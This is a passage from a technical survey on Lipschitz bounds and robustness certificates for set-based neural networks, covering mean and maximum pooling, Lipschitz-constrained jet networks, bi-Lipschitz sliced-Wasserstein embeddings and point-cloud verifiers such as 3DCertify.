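For deeper networks, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* provides proved local bounds by finding which units can change state within a region. It computes each unit's input at the region's centre, then multiplies a Lipschitz bound for that input by the region's radius to bound how far the input can move. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −0.8 at the centre and its input has Lipschitz bound 2. Within a radius of 0.3, the input stays between −1.4 and −0.2, so the unit stays off and contributes nothing. With the same Lipschitz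 bound, a unit that receives 1.0 at the centre has an input between 0.4 and 1.6, which it passes on unchanged. If every unit in a layer has a fixed state, the layer is affine, and the algorithm merges it with the next one into a single matrix. This removes the slack from both inactive units and misaligned layers.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes two local methods, Fast-Lip and CLEVER. Fast-Lip derives a local bound from the possible states of the ReLU units. CLEVER samples slopes near the input and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest one. Its estimates are tighter than Fast-Lip's bounds but have no formal certificate. Methods based on integer programming compute exact local constants, but only for small networks.

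Set networks can use local bounds element by element. Suppose point $v_i$ moves by $\delta_i \le r$, and let $\ell_i$ be a Lipschitz bound for the element network within distance $r$ of $v_i$. For mean pooling,

$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| \le L_\rho\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\,\delta_i.$$

If all points move by up to $\delta$, the network's bound contains the average of the local bounds instead of the largest. When half the points lie where the element network has slope 1 and half where it has slope 3, the factor is 2 instead of 3. The inequality covers points that move a short way, but an added point can land anywhere, so estimating its effect still requires a bound that holds everywhere.

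### Perturbing the test data

Nikolentzos and Skianis's perturbation tests measure lost accuracy directly. They compared mean and maximum pooling in networks with two layers on each side of the pooling step. In the first test, they took the point furthest from the origin among all the samples and added it to every test cloud. In the second, they added noise to every word vector of every test review, drawing each of the noise's 300 coordinates uniformly between 0 and 0.2.

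| Perturbation | Accuracy lost, mean | Accuracy lost, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme point added to each cloud | 2.0 ± 1.3 points | 20.1 ± 1.8 points |
| Noise on every word vector | 13.6 ± 7.1 points | 4.8 ± 3.7 points |

The first result is what we would expect from the bounds. One extra point among 101 carries less than 1% of the mass, so the EMD is small, but the Hausdorff distance is the full distance from that point to the nearest original point. Nikolentzos and Skianis compared these distances with the average distance from each cloud to the other test clouds of its class. On average, the perturbed cloud was 2.63 further from the original than the other clouds were in Hausdorff distance, but 1.18 closer in EMD. The perturbation was therefore too large in Hausdorff distance for any certificate of a useful size to have covered it.

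In the second test, the bounds do not predict the order. The noise has a positive average of 0.1 per coordinate, so it contains a common shift of length $0.1\sqrt{300} \approx 1.73$ and a random part of length about 1.0. Averaging over 20 words reduces the random part to 0.22 but leaves the common shift unchanged, so the average word vector moves by about 1.75. With noise between −0.1 and 0.1, it would have moved by only 0.22. The common shift therefore worsens mean pooling's result, which does not show how robust mean pooling is to noise that averages out.

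Nikolentzos and Skianis chose the range of the noise because its mean and standard deviation are close to those of the word vectors, so the noise and a typical word vector both have length about 2. The EMD and the Hausdorff distance between a review and its noisy version are also both about 2. The general bound for maximum pooling has an extra factor of 8, yet the network with maximum pooling lost less accuracy. The two networks also have different weights and margins, which affect how much accuracy they lose, and the spread between runs is nearly as large as the difference between the averages.

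### Shifted data

To test the theorem on shifted data, Nikolentzos and Skianis drew 2,000 reviews from Polarity, sorted them by length and divided them into ten bins of 200. They trained on the shortest or the longest reviews, tested on all bins and averaged over ten runs. They also used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, 2,000 of each, training on one type of product and testing on all four. In each case, they computed the correlation between the drop in accuracy and the distance $W_1$ between the source and target data.

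| Shift | Mean pooling, EMD | Maximum pooling, Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|
| Short reviews to longer ones | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Long reviews to shorter ones | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| One type of product to another | 0.92 | 0.94 |

These correlations suggest that the distance, which requires no labels for the new data, is useful for guessing where a network will do badly, but they do not validate the bound. The theorem limits the target error to at most the source error plus $2L\,W_1 + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best network in the class. Correlation does not change when one of the quantities is multiplied by a positive constant, so if $L$ were a thousand times larger, the bound would be useless and the correlation would still be 0.92. In their plots for review length, Nikolentzos and Skianis rescaled the distances so that the largest one matched the largest loss of accuracy,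 which removes the information about size. Testing the bound would require computing $L$, estimating $\lambda$ and comparing the full sum with the measured target error.

A high correlation can also have other causes. When the bins are ordered by length, the distance from the training bin and the difficulty of the task may both increase with the difference in length without one explaining the other. In four of the Amazon comparison's 16 combinations, the source and target are the same, so the distance and the loss are zero. If the calculation includes these four, they can produce most of the correlation alone. For example, if the other 12 distances and losses each varied by 15% around their averages and were unrelated to each other, the correlation over all 16 would still be about 0.92.

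### Accuracy and certificates

The pooling method with the loosest bound was the most accurate on ModelNet40, by a wide margin. The table gives averages over five runs. IMDB-BINARY is a graph classification task in which each graph is represented by the multiset of its node degrees. IMDB consists of film reviews averaging about 254 words, and the task is to predict the rating.

| Task | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
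|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 63.4% | 60.1% | 77.2% |
| IMDB-BINARY, accuracy | 67.0% | 70.2% | 61.4% |
| IMDB, prediction error (lower is better) | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.226 |

If the networks in the perturbation test started from these ModelNet40 accuracies, the single extreme point left the maximum at about 57% and the mean at about 61%, reversing their order.

In their conference slides, Nikolentzos and Skianis recommend choosing the pooling step whose matching distance best reflects similarity in the data: the maximum for shapes, the mean for documents, and the sum where elements correspond one to one. The results only partly fit this advice. Maximum pooling was also the best on Polarity, which consists of documents. They attribute this to a few strongly worded terms deciding whether a short review is positive, which makes extreme elements matter more than the average. This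 is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and a reader with a new collection of documents could not have used the guideline to choose between the mean and the maximum. On IMDB, mean pooling's lead over sum pooling is smaller than the spread between runs of the sum network.

None of these experiments reports certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change within a given distance. The published measurements therefore don't show how many clouds or reviews the bounds would certify, or at what distance. In the whole-network experiment, the last layer's weights and each test input's margin would have been enough to turn the bounds into certified radii.

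## Networks built to have a known constant

Apart from the constrained transformers in the section on attention, the networks so far were trained without a limit on their Lipschitz constant, and the bound was calculated afterwards. The alternative is to choose the bound first and restrict training to networks that satisfy it.

### Enforcing the constraint during training

The simplest method is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value after every training step. This makes the product bound 1, and multiplying the network's output by $L$ makes the bound $L$. The power method used to estimate the singular values gives slightly low results, so certifying the bound requires a more accurate calculation after training.

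Spectral normalisation controls only the largest singular value. If the others are 0.5, the layer halves every change in those directions, and a few such layers in a row can push the true constant far below 1. Orthogonal layers set all singular values to 1, so a square layer preserves every length. One way to get there is to repeat the step

$$W \leftarrow \tfrac12\, W\,(3I - W^\top W),$$

which turns each singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999. The step works for values between 0 and $\sqrt3$, so spectral normalisation comes first.

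ReLU still loses length, because it sets some coordinates to zero. Sorting activations, such as MaxMin for pairs and GroupSort for larger groups, avoid this. Near almost every input, sorting only reorders the coordinates, so it preserves lengths. If all layers are square and orthogonal and all activations sort, the derivative of the whole network is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal too. The network then preserves the length of every small change, so its true constant is 1, which equals the product bound. A bound fixed in advance can therefore be tighter than one computed afterwards, because the design rules out both misaligned layers and switched-off units. Sorting alone doesn't make the bound exact, since the MaxMin networks that Splittgerber trained without constraints had product bounds between 1.35 and 2.3 times their exact constants.

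The absolute value function shows how a norm constraint limits ReLU networks. The ReLU network for $|x|$ in the previous section has two matrices of norm $\sqrt2$. Dividing both by $\sqrt2$ leaves $|x|/2$, and no ReLU network with one hidden layer and norms of at most 1 produces a steeper V. Different units are active for large positive and large negative $x$, so the two arms of the V have to share the permitted norm. With MaxMin, the matrices $(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, both of norm 1, give $|x|$ exactly. MaxMin sorts the hidden pair $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$ into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the second matrix subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$.

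Some tasks require a network to use all of its permitted slope. In *Finding NEEMo*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2022) use a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to compute the energy mover's distance, which is the EMD with the particles' energies as mass. They train it to maximize the gap in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula. For the sets $\{-1, 1\}$ and $\{0, 0\}$, the EMD is 1, and the feature $|x|$ attains it. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network under the same constraint would return at most $\tfrac12$. Kitouni and colleagues use GroupSort and rely on a 2019 proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with constant 1. Their tests were small and synthetic, such as fitting three circles to particles placed on three circles.

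They also measure hidden vectors by their largest coordinate instead of their Euclidean length. Each row of the first matrix has Euclidean length at most 1, and in every later row the absolute values sum to at most 1. For maximum pooling, this removes the factor $\sqrt K$ from the Hausdorff bound, because if every feature has constant 1, each pooled coordinate changes by at most the Hausdorff distance. The certified radius becomes the margin divided by $2L$ instead of $\sqrt2\,L$, because if every class score can change by $L$ times the distance, the margin can shrink by twice that.

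### Lipschitz Energy Flow Networks

In a simulated jet, a quark or gluon first radiates more quarks and gluons, a process physicists can calculate step by step. These then bind into hadrons, the particles that a detector records. Nobody can calculate this binding, called hadronisation, from first principles, so simulations rely on adjustable models. If a network's output changes a lot during hadronisation, the output depends on the hadronisation model as well as on the physics.

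The Energy Flow Networks (EFNs) of Komiske and colleagues ignore particles of zero energy and splits into particles with the same direction. Bright-Thonney, Nachman and Thaler (2023), in *Safe but Incalculable*, show that this does not make them insensitive to hadronisation. An EFN has the form

$$f(J) = F\Big(\sum_i z_i\, \Phi(p_i)\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the direction of particle $i$, given by two angles, and $z_i$ is its share of the jet's momentum. Since the shares sum to about 1, this is a weighted mean, and the proof for mean pooling carries over with these weights. If $\Phi$ and $F$ both have constant $L$, then

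$$|f(J) - f(J')| \le R\,L^2\, d_{\text{EMD}}(J, J'),$$

where the mass is the momentum share and the distance counts angles in units of the jet radius $R$. The Lipschitz version, the L-EFN, enforces $L = 1$ by spectral normalisation. The paper imposes the limit $L$ on each weight matrix separately, which gives $\Phi$ and $F$ constant $L$ only if $L = 1$. With three layers and a limit of 2 on each, their bounds would be 8.

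The test uses collisions simulated with the program Pythia, 200,000 that produce quark jets and 200,000 that produce gluon jets. The networks $\Phi$ and $F$ have three layers each, 60 and 80 units wide. Bright-Thonney and colleagues trained each design ten times to distinguish jets before hadronisation from the same jets afterwards, which an insensitive network should not be able to do. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair of jets, one from before hadronisation and one from after, which is 0.5 for guessing.

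| Network | Quark jets, AUC | Gluon jets, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EFN | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| L-EFN | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| EFN with a single pooled feature | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| L-EFN with a single pooled feature | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Plots of the single-feature networks show that the EFN's signal comes from near the jet's axis. Its feature is zero on the axis and peaks within about 0.02 of it, in jets of radius 1. A feature with a slope of at most 1 can rise by only 0.02 over that distance. The angularities $\sum_i z_i\,\theta_i^\beta$, a classical family of jet measurements in which $\theta_i$ is the particle's angle from the axis, behave like the EFN's feature. For $\beta = 1$ the Lipschitz constant is 1. For $\beta < 1$ the slope grows without limit near the axis, so there is no finite constant. (The paper gives the constant as $\beta$, which holds only for $\beta \ge 1$.) As $\beta$ falls, the angularities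 separate the two stages increasingly well, until $\beta$ reaches about 0.02.

The bound alone doesn't explain the L-EFN's low AUC. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks the jets, and scaling all the scores by the same positive factor doesn't change the ranking. Because ReLU commutes with positive scaling, dividing each of the trained EFN's weight matrices by its norm and shrinking the biases to match reduces every score before the final sigmoid by the same factor, up to a constant shift. The resulting network satisfies the constraint that the paper describes and still has an AUC of 0.96. Training probably missed this solution because its scores differ by so little that the loss barely improves. The bound limits how far a score moves, but whether that movement is large depends on how widely the scores spread, just as a certificate depends on the margin.

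For comparison, Bright-Thonney and colleagues trained particle flow networks, which add up features of the particles without weighting them by energy. These networks separated the two stages almost perfectly, and spectral normalisation made them only slightly worse. They conclude that a constrained network remains expressive. The result also fits the earlier analysis of sum pooling, because hadronisation creates many particles and each unpaired element can contribute as much as $\|\phi(0)\|$, however small it is. In the simulated Z-boson events of *Learning the Geometry of Collider Events with Metric-Aware Deep Sets* (Hay, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the median number of particles rises from 29 to 110. That paper's sum-pooling network predicts the energy mover's distance between events with an average error of 0.9%. But when Hay and colleagues added a particle and let its momentum shrink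 towards zero, the exact distance returned to its old value while the prediction stayed a small, fixed amount away.

On the realistic task of telling quark jets from gluon jets, the L-EFN performed exactly as well as the angularity with $\beta = 1$. The unconstrained EFN and both particle flow networks did better. But the L-EFN's performance barely dropped when Bright-Thonney and colleagues trained it on jets before hadronisation and tested it on jets after. The EFN's performance dropped only a little, so the extreme sensitivity seen in the first test was mostly absent. The particle flow networks' performance dropped more.

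They also checked the bound by plotting the change in output against the energy mover's distance between the two stages of each jet. The angularity with $\beta = 1$ came close to the limit. The L-EFN stayed well below it, even before the sigmoid was applied, so the bound fixed in advance was not tight. These results come from a single model of hadronisation.

### The Stable Rank Network

The second case includes a certified accuracy, which the measurements in the previous section lacked. Its inputs are persistence diagrams, which summarise the shape of a point cloud. To construct a diagram, we grow a ball around every point, all at the same rate. As the balls merge, they form loops, which fill in as the balls grow further. Each loop contributes one point $(a, b)$ to the diagram, where $a$ is the radius at which the loop appears and $b$ the radius at which it vanishes. The diagram is a multiset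 of such points.

The usual distance between diagrams, the bottleneck distance, pairs their points one to one and takes the largest change in any coordinate. An unpaired point moves to the nearest place on the diagonal $a = b$, a change of $(b-a)/2$ in each coordinate. Loops that vanish as soon as they appear therefore add nothing to the distance, so the diagonal plays the role that the origin plays in the matching distance.

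Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, build a classifier with constant 1 in this distance. The version behind their reported results works in two steps:

1. Compute half the lifetime, $(b-a)/2$, of every loop, sort these numbers from largest to smallest and fill up with zeros.
2. Pass the list through five layers of neurons of the form $\|x - w\|_\infty + b$, where $x$ is the layer's input, $w$ and $b$ are trained, and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute coordinate.

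If the bottleneck distance between two diagrams is $\varepsilon$, every paired loop changes its half-lifetime by at most $\varepsilon$, and every unpaired loop has a half-lifetime of at most $\varepsilon$, which is replaced by zero. Sorting cannot increase the largest change, so each entry of the list moves by at most $\varepsilon$. By the triangle inequality, each neuron also has Lipschitz constant 1 in the largest-coordinate norm, so the certified radius is half the margin. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) The list contains only lifetimes, so it discards the radius at which each loop appears. The general design first rescales the radii with a trained function, which can recover some of this information, but it gave similar accuracy on this dataset.

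The ORBIT5K dataset contains 5,000 clouds of 1,000 points in the unit square. A simple formula generates each cloud using one of five values of a parameter $r$, and the task is to identify that value. Agerberg and colleagues compared their network with PersLay, an unconstrained classifier based on Deep Sets. They attacked PersLay by moving points of the diagram and adding new ones near the diagonal.

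| Change in bottleneck distance | Stable Rank Network, certified accuracy | PersLay, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 84.4% |
| 0.00001 | 79.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.8% | 27.4% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 24.8% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 24.8% |

The comparison favours PersLay, because a stronger attack could lower its figures further, while the certified figures are guaranteed minimums. The added points probably caused PersLay's collapse at a distance of 0.00001. Adding a point close to the diagonal changes a diagram very little in bottleneck distance, but an ordinary element network can still give that point a feature vector with a large norm.

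The average distance between two diagrams of the same class ranges from 0.9 to 5.0, so a distance of 1 is not small for these diagrams. It corresponds to only a modest change in the clouds themselves. The diagrams' coordinates are scaled up by 1,000. If they record ball radii, as the paper describes, moving every point of a cloud by at most $\delta$ changes the scaled diagram by at most $1{,}000\,\delta$. A certified radius of 1 then covers movements of up to 0.001, compared with an average nearest-neighbour distance of about 0.016 for 1,000 random points in a unit square.

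### A prescribed constant without training

The third construction dispenses with training altogether. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, start from reference inputs $B_1, \dots, B_M$ with known values $a_1, \dots, a_M$ and define

$$\hat f(X) = \tfrac12\Big[\min_m\big(a_m + L\,d(X, B_m)\big) + \max_m\big(a_m - L\,d(X, B_m)\big)\Big].$$

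If the values are consistent with constant $L$, the first term is the highest value that an $L$-Lipschitz function could take at $X$, the second is the lowest, and the formula returns their midpoint. With $L = 1$ and two references at distance 2 whose values are 0 and 1, an input at distance 1 from both can have any value from 0 to 1, and the formula gives 0.5. Each expression in brackets is $L$-Lipschitz in $X$, and minimums, maximums and averages preserve this, so $\hat f$ has bound $L$ for any data. For noisy data, Hong and colleagues first average the values of nearby examples.

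The formula works for any metric. For point clouds they choose

$$d(X,Y) = \|\operatorname{mean}\phi(X) - \operatorname{mean}\phi(Y)\|_\infty$$

with a fixed ReLU element network $\phi$. This distance depends only on the pooled vectors, so $\hat f$ is a Deep Sets network with mean pooling, and a ReLU output network can compute the minimum and maximum exactly.

The prescribed constant therefore refers to this distance between pooled features, not to the EMD. If every feature has Lipschitz constant 1, this distance is at most the EMD, so the network also has bound $L$ under the EMD. A bound under the EMD does not imply the same bound under the pooled-feature distance, because two clouds can be far apart in EMD but close in pooled features. The approximation theorem covers only functions that are $L$-Lipschitz in the pooled-feature distance, which may exclude many that are $L$-Lipschitz under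 the EMD.

The theorem also assumes that $\phi$ gives different clouds different averages. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, show why this is a strong assumption. A ReLU network is affine around almost every point $x$, so for small $t$ its average output is the same on $\{x-t, x+t\}$ and $\{x-2t, x+2t\}$. A ReLU $\phi$ can therefore satisfy the assumption on a finite collection of clouds, but not on all clouds in a region of space.

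Hong and colleagues have tested the construction only on points on a line or in a plane, not on point clouds. In one experiment, with 50 noise-free examples in two dimensions and a target function with Lipschitz constant 1, the formula had a mean squared error of 0.0026, compared with 0.00006 and 0.00007 for two trained ReLU networks. The largest slope they found was 1.03 in the formula, and 1.11 and 1.09 in the trained networks. High-dimensional inputs would be harder, because for noisy data their theorem requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(s+2)}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$. Here $s$ is the dimension of the input space, which can be 300 for clouds of 100 points in three-dimensional space.

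### What an upper bound leaves out

A network judged only by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant can do well by discarding information. For example, a function that gives every input the same output has Lipschitz constant 0 and an infinite certified radius, but its certified accuracy on ORBIT5K would be only 20% at every radius.

A bi-Lipschitz function also has a lower bound. There are constants $0 < c \le C$ with

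$$c\,d(X,Y) \le \|f(X) - f(Y)\| \le C\,d(X,Y)$$

for all inputs, so distinct sets stay apart in proportion to their distance. The ratio $C/c$ limits how much $f$ can distort relative distances. A search for nearest neighbours among the output vectors, for example, then gives approximately the right neighbours among the sets.

Amir and colleagues proved that sum pooling can never achieve this if the element network $\phi$ is differentiable at even one point $x$. Compare the two-element sets $\{x+t, x-t\}$ and $\{x, x\}$, where $t$ is a short vector. All the mass has to travel $\|t\|$, so the EMD is $\|t\|$. Differentiability means that

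$$\phi(x+t) = \phi(x) + At + \text{(remainder)}, \qquad \phi(x-t) = \phi(x) - At + \text{(remainder)},$$

where $A$ is the derivative at $x$ and the remainders shrink faster than $\|t\|$. In the sum, $At$ and $-At$ cancel. The sum over the first set therefore differs from $2\phi(x)$, the sum over the second, only by the remainders, and the ratio of output distance to input distance tends to 0. Halving both sums gives the same result for the mean.

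For example, with $\phi(v) = e^v$ and $x = 0$, the averages differ by about $t^2/2$. At $t = 0.1$ this difference is 0.005, which is 1/20 of the EMD, and at $t = 0.01$ it is 1/200 of the EMD. With a ReLU network, the remainders are zero once $t$ is small enough, so the network cannot distinguish the two sets.

Almost every element network $\phi$ satisfies the condition. By Rademacher's theorem, a function with a finite Lipschitz constant is differentiable almost everywhere, so no element network covered by the upper bounds in the earlier sections has a lower bound after sum or mean pooling. Adding an output network with a finite constant does not restore the lower bound, since it stretches the shrinking difference by at most a fixed factor. The failure is easier to see with maximum pooling, because moving a point that attains no maximum does not change the output.

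Sum pooling can meet the weaker requirement of telling any two different sets apart. Amir and colleagues proved that one layer of random weights with a smooth activation such as tanh or the sigmoid almost surely gives different sums to any two different multisets of up to $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, provided it has $2nd+1$ features. For 100 points in three-dimensional space, that is 601 features, and no continuous $\phi$ can do this with fewer than 300. They also measured $c/C$ on at least 500,000 random pairs of sets for each setting. In narrow networks, the ratio was exactly zero for ReLU and positive for the smooth activations. It rose with more features but stayed small, and over all possible pairs it would be zero for every network they tried.

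### Sorted projections

Sorting solves the two-element problem. For real numbers, $\{x+t, x-t\}$ sorts into $(x-t, x+t)$ and $\{x,x\}$ into $(x,x)$, so the difference between the lists is proportional to $t$. More generally, the Wasserstein-2 distance between two sets of $n$ numbers equals the Euclidean distance between their sorted lists, divided by $\sqrt n$.

Vectors have no natural order, but their projections onto a direction do. Balan, Haghani and Singh built an embedding on this idea in 2022:

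1. Choose $m$ random directions.
2. Project all $n$ elements onto each direction, which gives $m$ lists of $n$ numbers.
3. Sort each list and join the lists into one vector.

A few directions are not enough to tell all sets apart. For example, $\{(0,0),(1,1)\}$ and $\{(0,1),(1,0)\}$ both project to $\{0,1\}$ on either axis, so separating them takes a third direction, such as the diagonal. *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures* (Amir and Dym, 2024) reports that the first proof that the embedding is bi-Lipschitz for almost every choice of directions needed exponentially many directions, while a later proof needed $2nd+1$ for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For 100 points in three dimensions, that means 601 directions and an output of 60,100 numbers.

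These guarantees hold only when all sets have the same size. Repeating elements until the sizes match works in principle, but the common size is the least common multiple of all possible sizes. For sets of up to 10 elements, it is 2,520, and for up to 20, it is about 233 million. Padding the shorter list gives vectors of equal length but loses the original guarantee.

### The Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein embedding

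Amir and Dym avoid the problem by replacing the sorted list with a function. The quantile function $Q(s)$ of a set of numbers runs through the sorted values as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays on each value for a stretch equal to its share of the mass. For $\{2, 5\}$ it is 2 on the first half and 5 on the second. For $\{2, 5, 5\}$ it switches at one third. Sets of every size thus become functions on the same interval. Each output coordinate then takes three steps:

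1. Draw a random direction $v$ and a random frequency $\xi \ge 0$.
2. Project the set onto $v$ and form the quantile function $Q$ of the projections.
3. Return $\;2(1+\xi)\int_0^1 Q(s)\cos(2\pi\xi s)\,ds.$

The frequencies have probability density $(1+\xi)^{-2}$, which cancels the factor $(1+\xi)$ once the outputs are squared. The average squared difference between two sets' coordinates is therefore their squared sliced Wasserstein distance, by Parseval's theorem, which equates the total squared size of a function with that of its frequency components. The sliced Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square, over all directions, of the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two sets' projections.

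In the two-element example on the line, the quantile functions differ by $-t$ on the first half of the interval and by $t$ on the second. At frequency $\tfrac12$, these differences no longer cancel, and the coordinate changes by about $1.9\,t$.

With $m \ge 2Nd+1$ coordinates, the embedding is bi-Lipschitz with probability 1 on all multisets of up to $N$ vectors, under the EMD and every other Wasserstein-$p$ distance. For 100 points in three-dimensional space, 601 numbers are enough, a hundredth of what the sorted projections need. Like the EMD, the embedding does not change when every element of a set is duplicated, but one more coordinate can record the set's size. If the elements may carry arbitrary weights, $2Nd+2N-1$ coordinates are still enough to distinguish all inputs, but Amir and Dym proved that no embedding of these weighted inputs into a finite-dimensional Euclidean space is bi-Lipschitz.

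The theorem guarantees that $c$ and $C$ exist without giving their values. An upper limit on $C$ is easy to find. The cosine never exceeds 1 in size, the integral of $|Q - Q'|$ is the EMD between the projected sets, and projecting never increases distances. One coordinate therefore has constant at most $2(1+\xi)$ under the EMD, and the whole embedding has the Lipschitz bound

$$2\,\Big(\sum_{k=1}^m (1+\xi_k)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

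This number can be used in a certificate, but it may be large because a few of the hundreds of random frequencies are very high. No comparable formula is available for $c$, so the distortion $C/c$ of a given embedding is unknown.

In their main experiment, Amir and Dym trained networks to predict the EMD between two sets. They compared their embedding with PSWE, an earlier embedding based on the same sliced distance, by using both in the same architecture. They also compared it with ProductNet, a Deep Sets design. The table gives the average relative error on six datasets. The spheres and the uniform sets are synthetic, the objects come from ModelNet40, and RNAseq contains gene expression data in 2,000 dimensions.

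| Dataset | Fourier embedding | PSWE | ProductNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy spheres, 3 dimensions | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Noisy spheres, 6 dimensions | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Uniform, 2 dimensions | 2.4% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Objects, 20–199 points | 2.9% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| Objects, 2,047 points | 2.6% | 2.4% | 14.0% |
| RNAseq | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The Fourier embedding was best on four datasets and PSWE on the other two. PSWE has no lower bound. Amir and Dym constructed a set of 5 points and a set of 200 that it maps to the same vector, although the sliced distance between the sets is 0.073. PSWE's good results suggest that much of the gain over ProductNet comes from sorted projections, and less from the bi-Lipschitz guarantee. The Fourier embedding trained faster, in 2 to 14 minutes compared with 33 to 79 for PSWE.

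The second experiment classified ModelNet40 objects with the embedding followed by an ordinary network. With 300,000 parameters or more, this model reached 85.7% to 86.8% accuracy, slightly above the 84.4% to 85.6% of a standard PointNet implementation. The gap was much larger for small networks, where the model reached 83.5% with 31,000 parameters and a PointNet with 35,000 reached 54.1%. These results support the idea that the embedding keeps more of the input's geometry. They provide little evidence about robustness, because the network after the embedding has no enforced Lipschitz constant, and Amir and Dym neither perturbed the point clouds nor computed certificates.

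### Hölder bounds

Sum pooling satisfies a weaker kind of lower bound. A function has a lower Hölder bound with exponent $\alpha$ if

$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| \ge c\,d(X,Y)^\alpha$$

for some $c > 0$. With $\alpha = 1$ this is the lower Lipschitz bound. Larger exponents guarantee less for sets that are close together. At distance 0.01 and with $c = 1$, the outputs must differ by 0.01 for $\alpha = 1$, by 0.001 for $\alpha = \tfrac32$ and by only 0.000001 for $\alpha = 3$.

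Davidson and Dym studied such bounds for networks with random weights, averaging over the weights. For sums of random ReLU features, they proved a lower bound with exponent $\tfrac32$. The two-element example shows where this number comes from. Take the feature $\operatorname{ReLU}(v - b)$ with $b$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and compare the averages over $\{t, -t\}$ and $\{0, 0\}$. If the kink at $b$ lies outside the interval from $-t$ to $t$, the averages agree. It lies inside with probability $t$, and the averages then differ by $(t-|b|)/2$. The mean squared difference is therefore

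$$\int_{-t}^{t}\Big(\frac{t-|b|}{2}\Big)^2\,\frac{db}{2} = \frac{t^3}{12},$$

and its square root is about $0.29\,t^{3/2}$.

Smooth activations do worse. For two elements, the difference is already of order $t^2$, as in the example with $e^v$. The sets $\{0, 3t, 5t, 6t\}$ and $\{t, 2t, 4t, 7t\}$ have EMD $t$ but the same sum and the same sum of squares, so the sums of any smooth feature over them differ only by order $t^3$. Larger sets can have more equal power sums, so no single exponent works for all set sizes.

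For a fixed network, the ranking of the two activations reverses. With enough features, a smooth activation gives different outputs for every pair of different multisets, though for some pairs the outputs differ by less than a computer's rounding error. A ReLU network of any finite width gives exactly the same output for some pairs. The exponent $\tfrac32$ describes only the average over random draws of its weights.

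## Other certificates for point-cloud classifiers

A Lipschitz bound has to hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs that look nothing like real data. Two other families of certificates avoid this requirement. Verifiers take a small range of inputs around one cloud and track it through the network. Voting methods classify many altered copies or parts of the cloud and certify the majority label. Researchers have applied both to point clouds since 2021.

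### Following a range through the network

A verifier starts from a set of allowed inputs, such as all versions of a cloud in which no coordinate changes by more than $\varepsilon$. It then bounds each neuron's value over all these inputs, layer by layer. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere within the final layer's bounds, the verifier certifies the label.

The simplest bounds on neuron values are intervals. Take a network with output $\operatorname{ReLU}(x) - \operatorname{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and let $x$ vary between 0.9 and 1.1. The first neuron lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0.3 and 0.7. The output is actually always 0.5, but intervals ignore the fact that both neurons depend on the same $x$. Linear bounds keep this dependence. They represent the neurons as $x$ and $x - 0.5$, so the difference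 is exactly 0.5. The network's global Lipschitz constant is 1, because its slope is 1 between 0 and 0.5, so even the exact constant would allow the output to move by 0.1 from its value at $x = 1$.

If a neuron's range includes zero, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. For $z$ between −1 and 3, $\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$ is at least $z$ and at most $0.75z + 0.75$. The verifier then substitutes such lines backwards through the layers to get bounds in terms of the input coordinates.

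Max pooling is harder to enclose because it combines hundreds or thousands of neurons. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, built the first verifier for point clouds, 3DCertify, and improved this step. Suppose $x_1$ lies between −1 and 0.25 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The earlier verifier DeepPoly used the constant 1 as the upper limit for their maximum. 3DCertify computes the convex hull of the possible cases and obtains

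$$\max(x_1, x_2) \le 0.25 + 0.75\,x_2,$$

which is much lower when $x_2$ is small. The cost of a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so 3DCertify pools groups of at most ten and then pools the results.

Lorenz and colleagues tested PointNets without alignment networks on ModelNet40, training a separate network for each cloud size. The table shows the share of correctly classified clouds, from a sample of 100, that they certified for every rotation of up to 3° about the vertical axis.

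| Upper limit for max pooling | 16 points | 64 points | 256 points | 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 95.1% | 91.3% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| 3DCertify | 97.5% | 93.5% | 66.7% | 37.1% |

For larger rotations, they split the range of angles into 2° pieces and verified each one, which certified 95.7% of 64-point clouds for rotations up to 60°. Rotating about three axes multiplies the number of pieces, and they certified 58.7% for rotations up to 5° about each axis.

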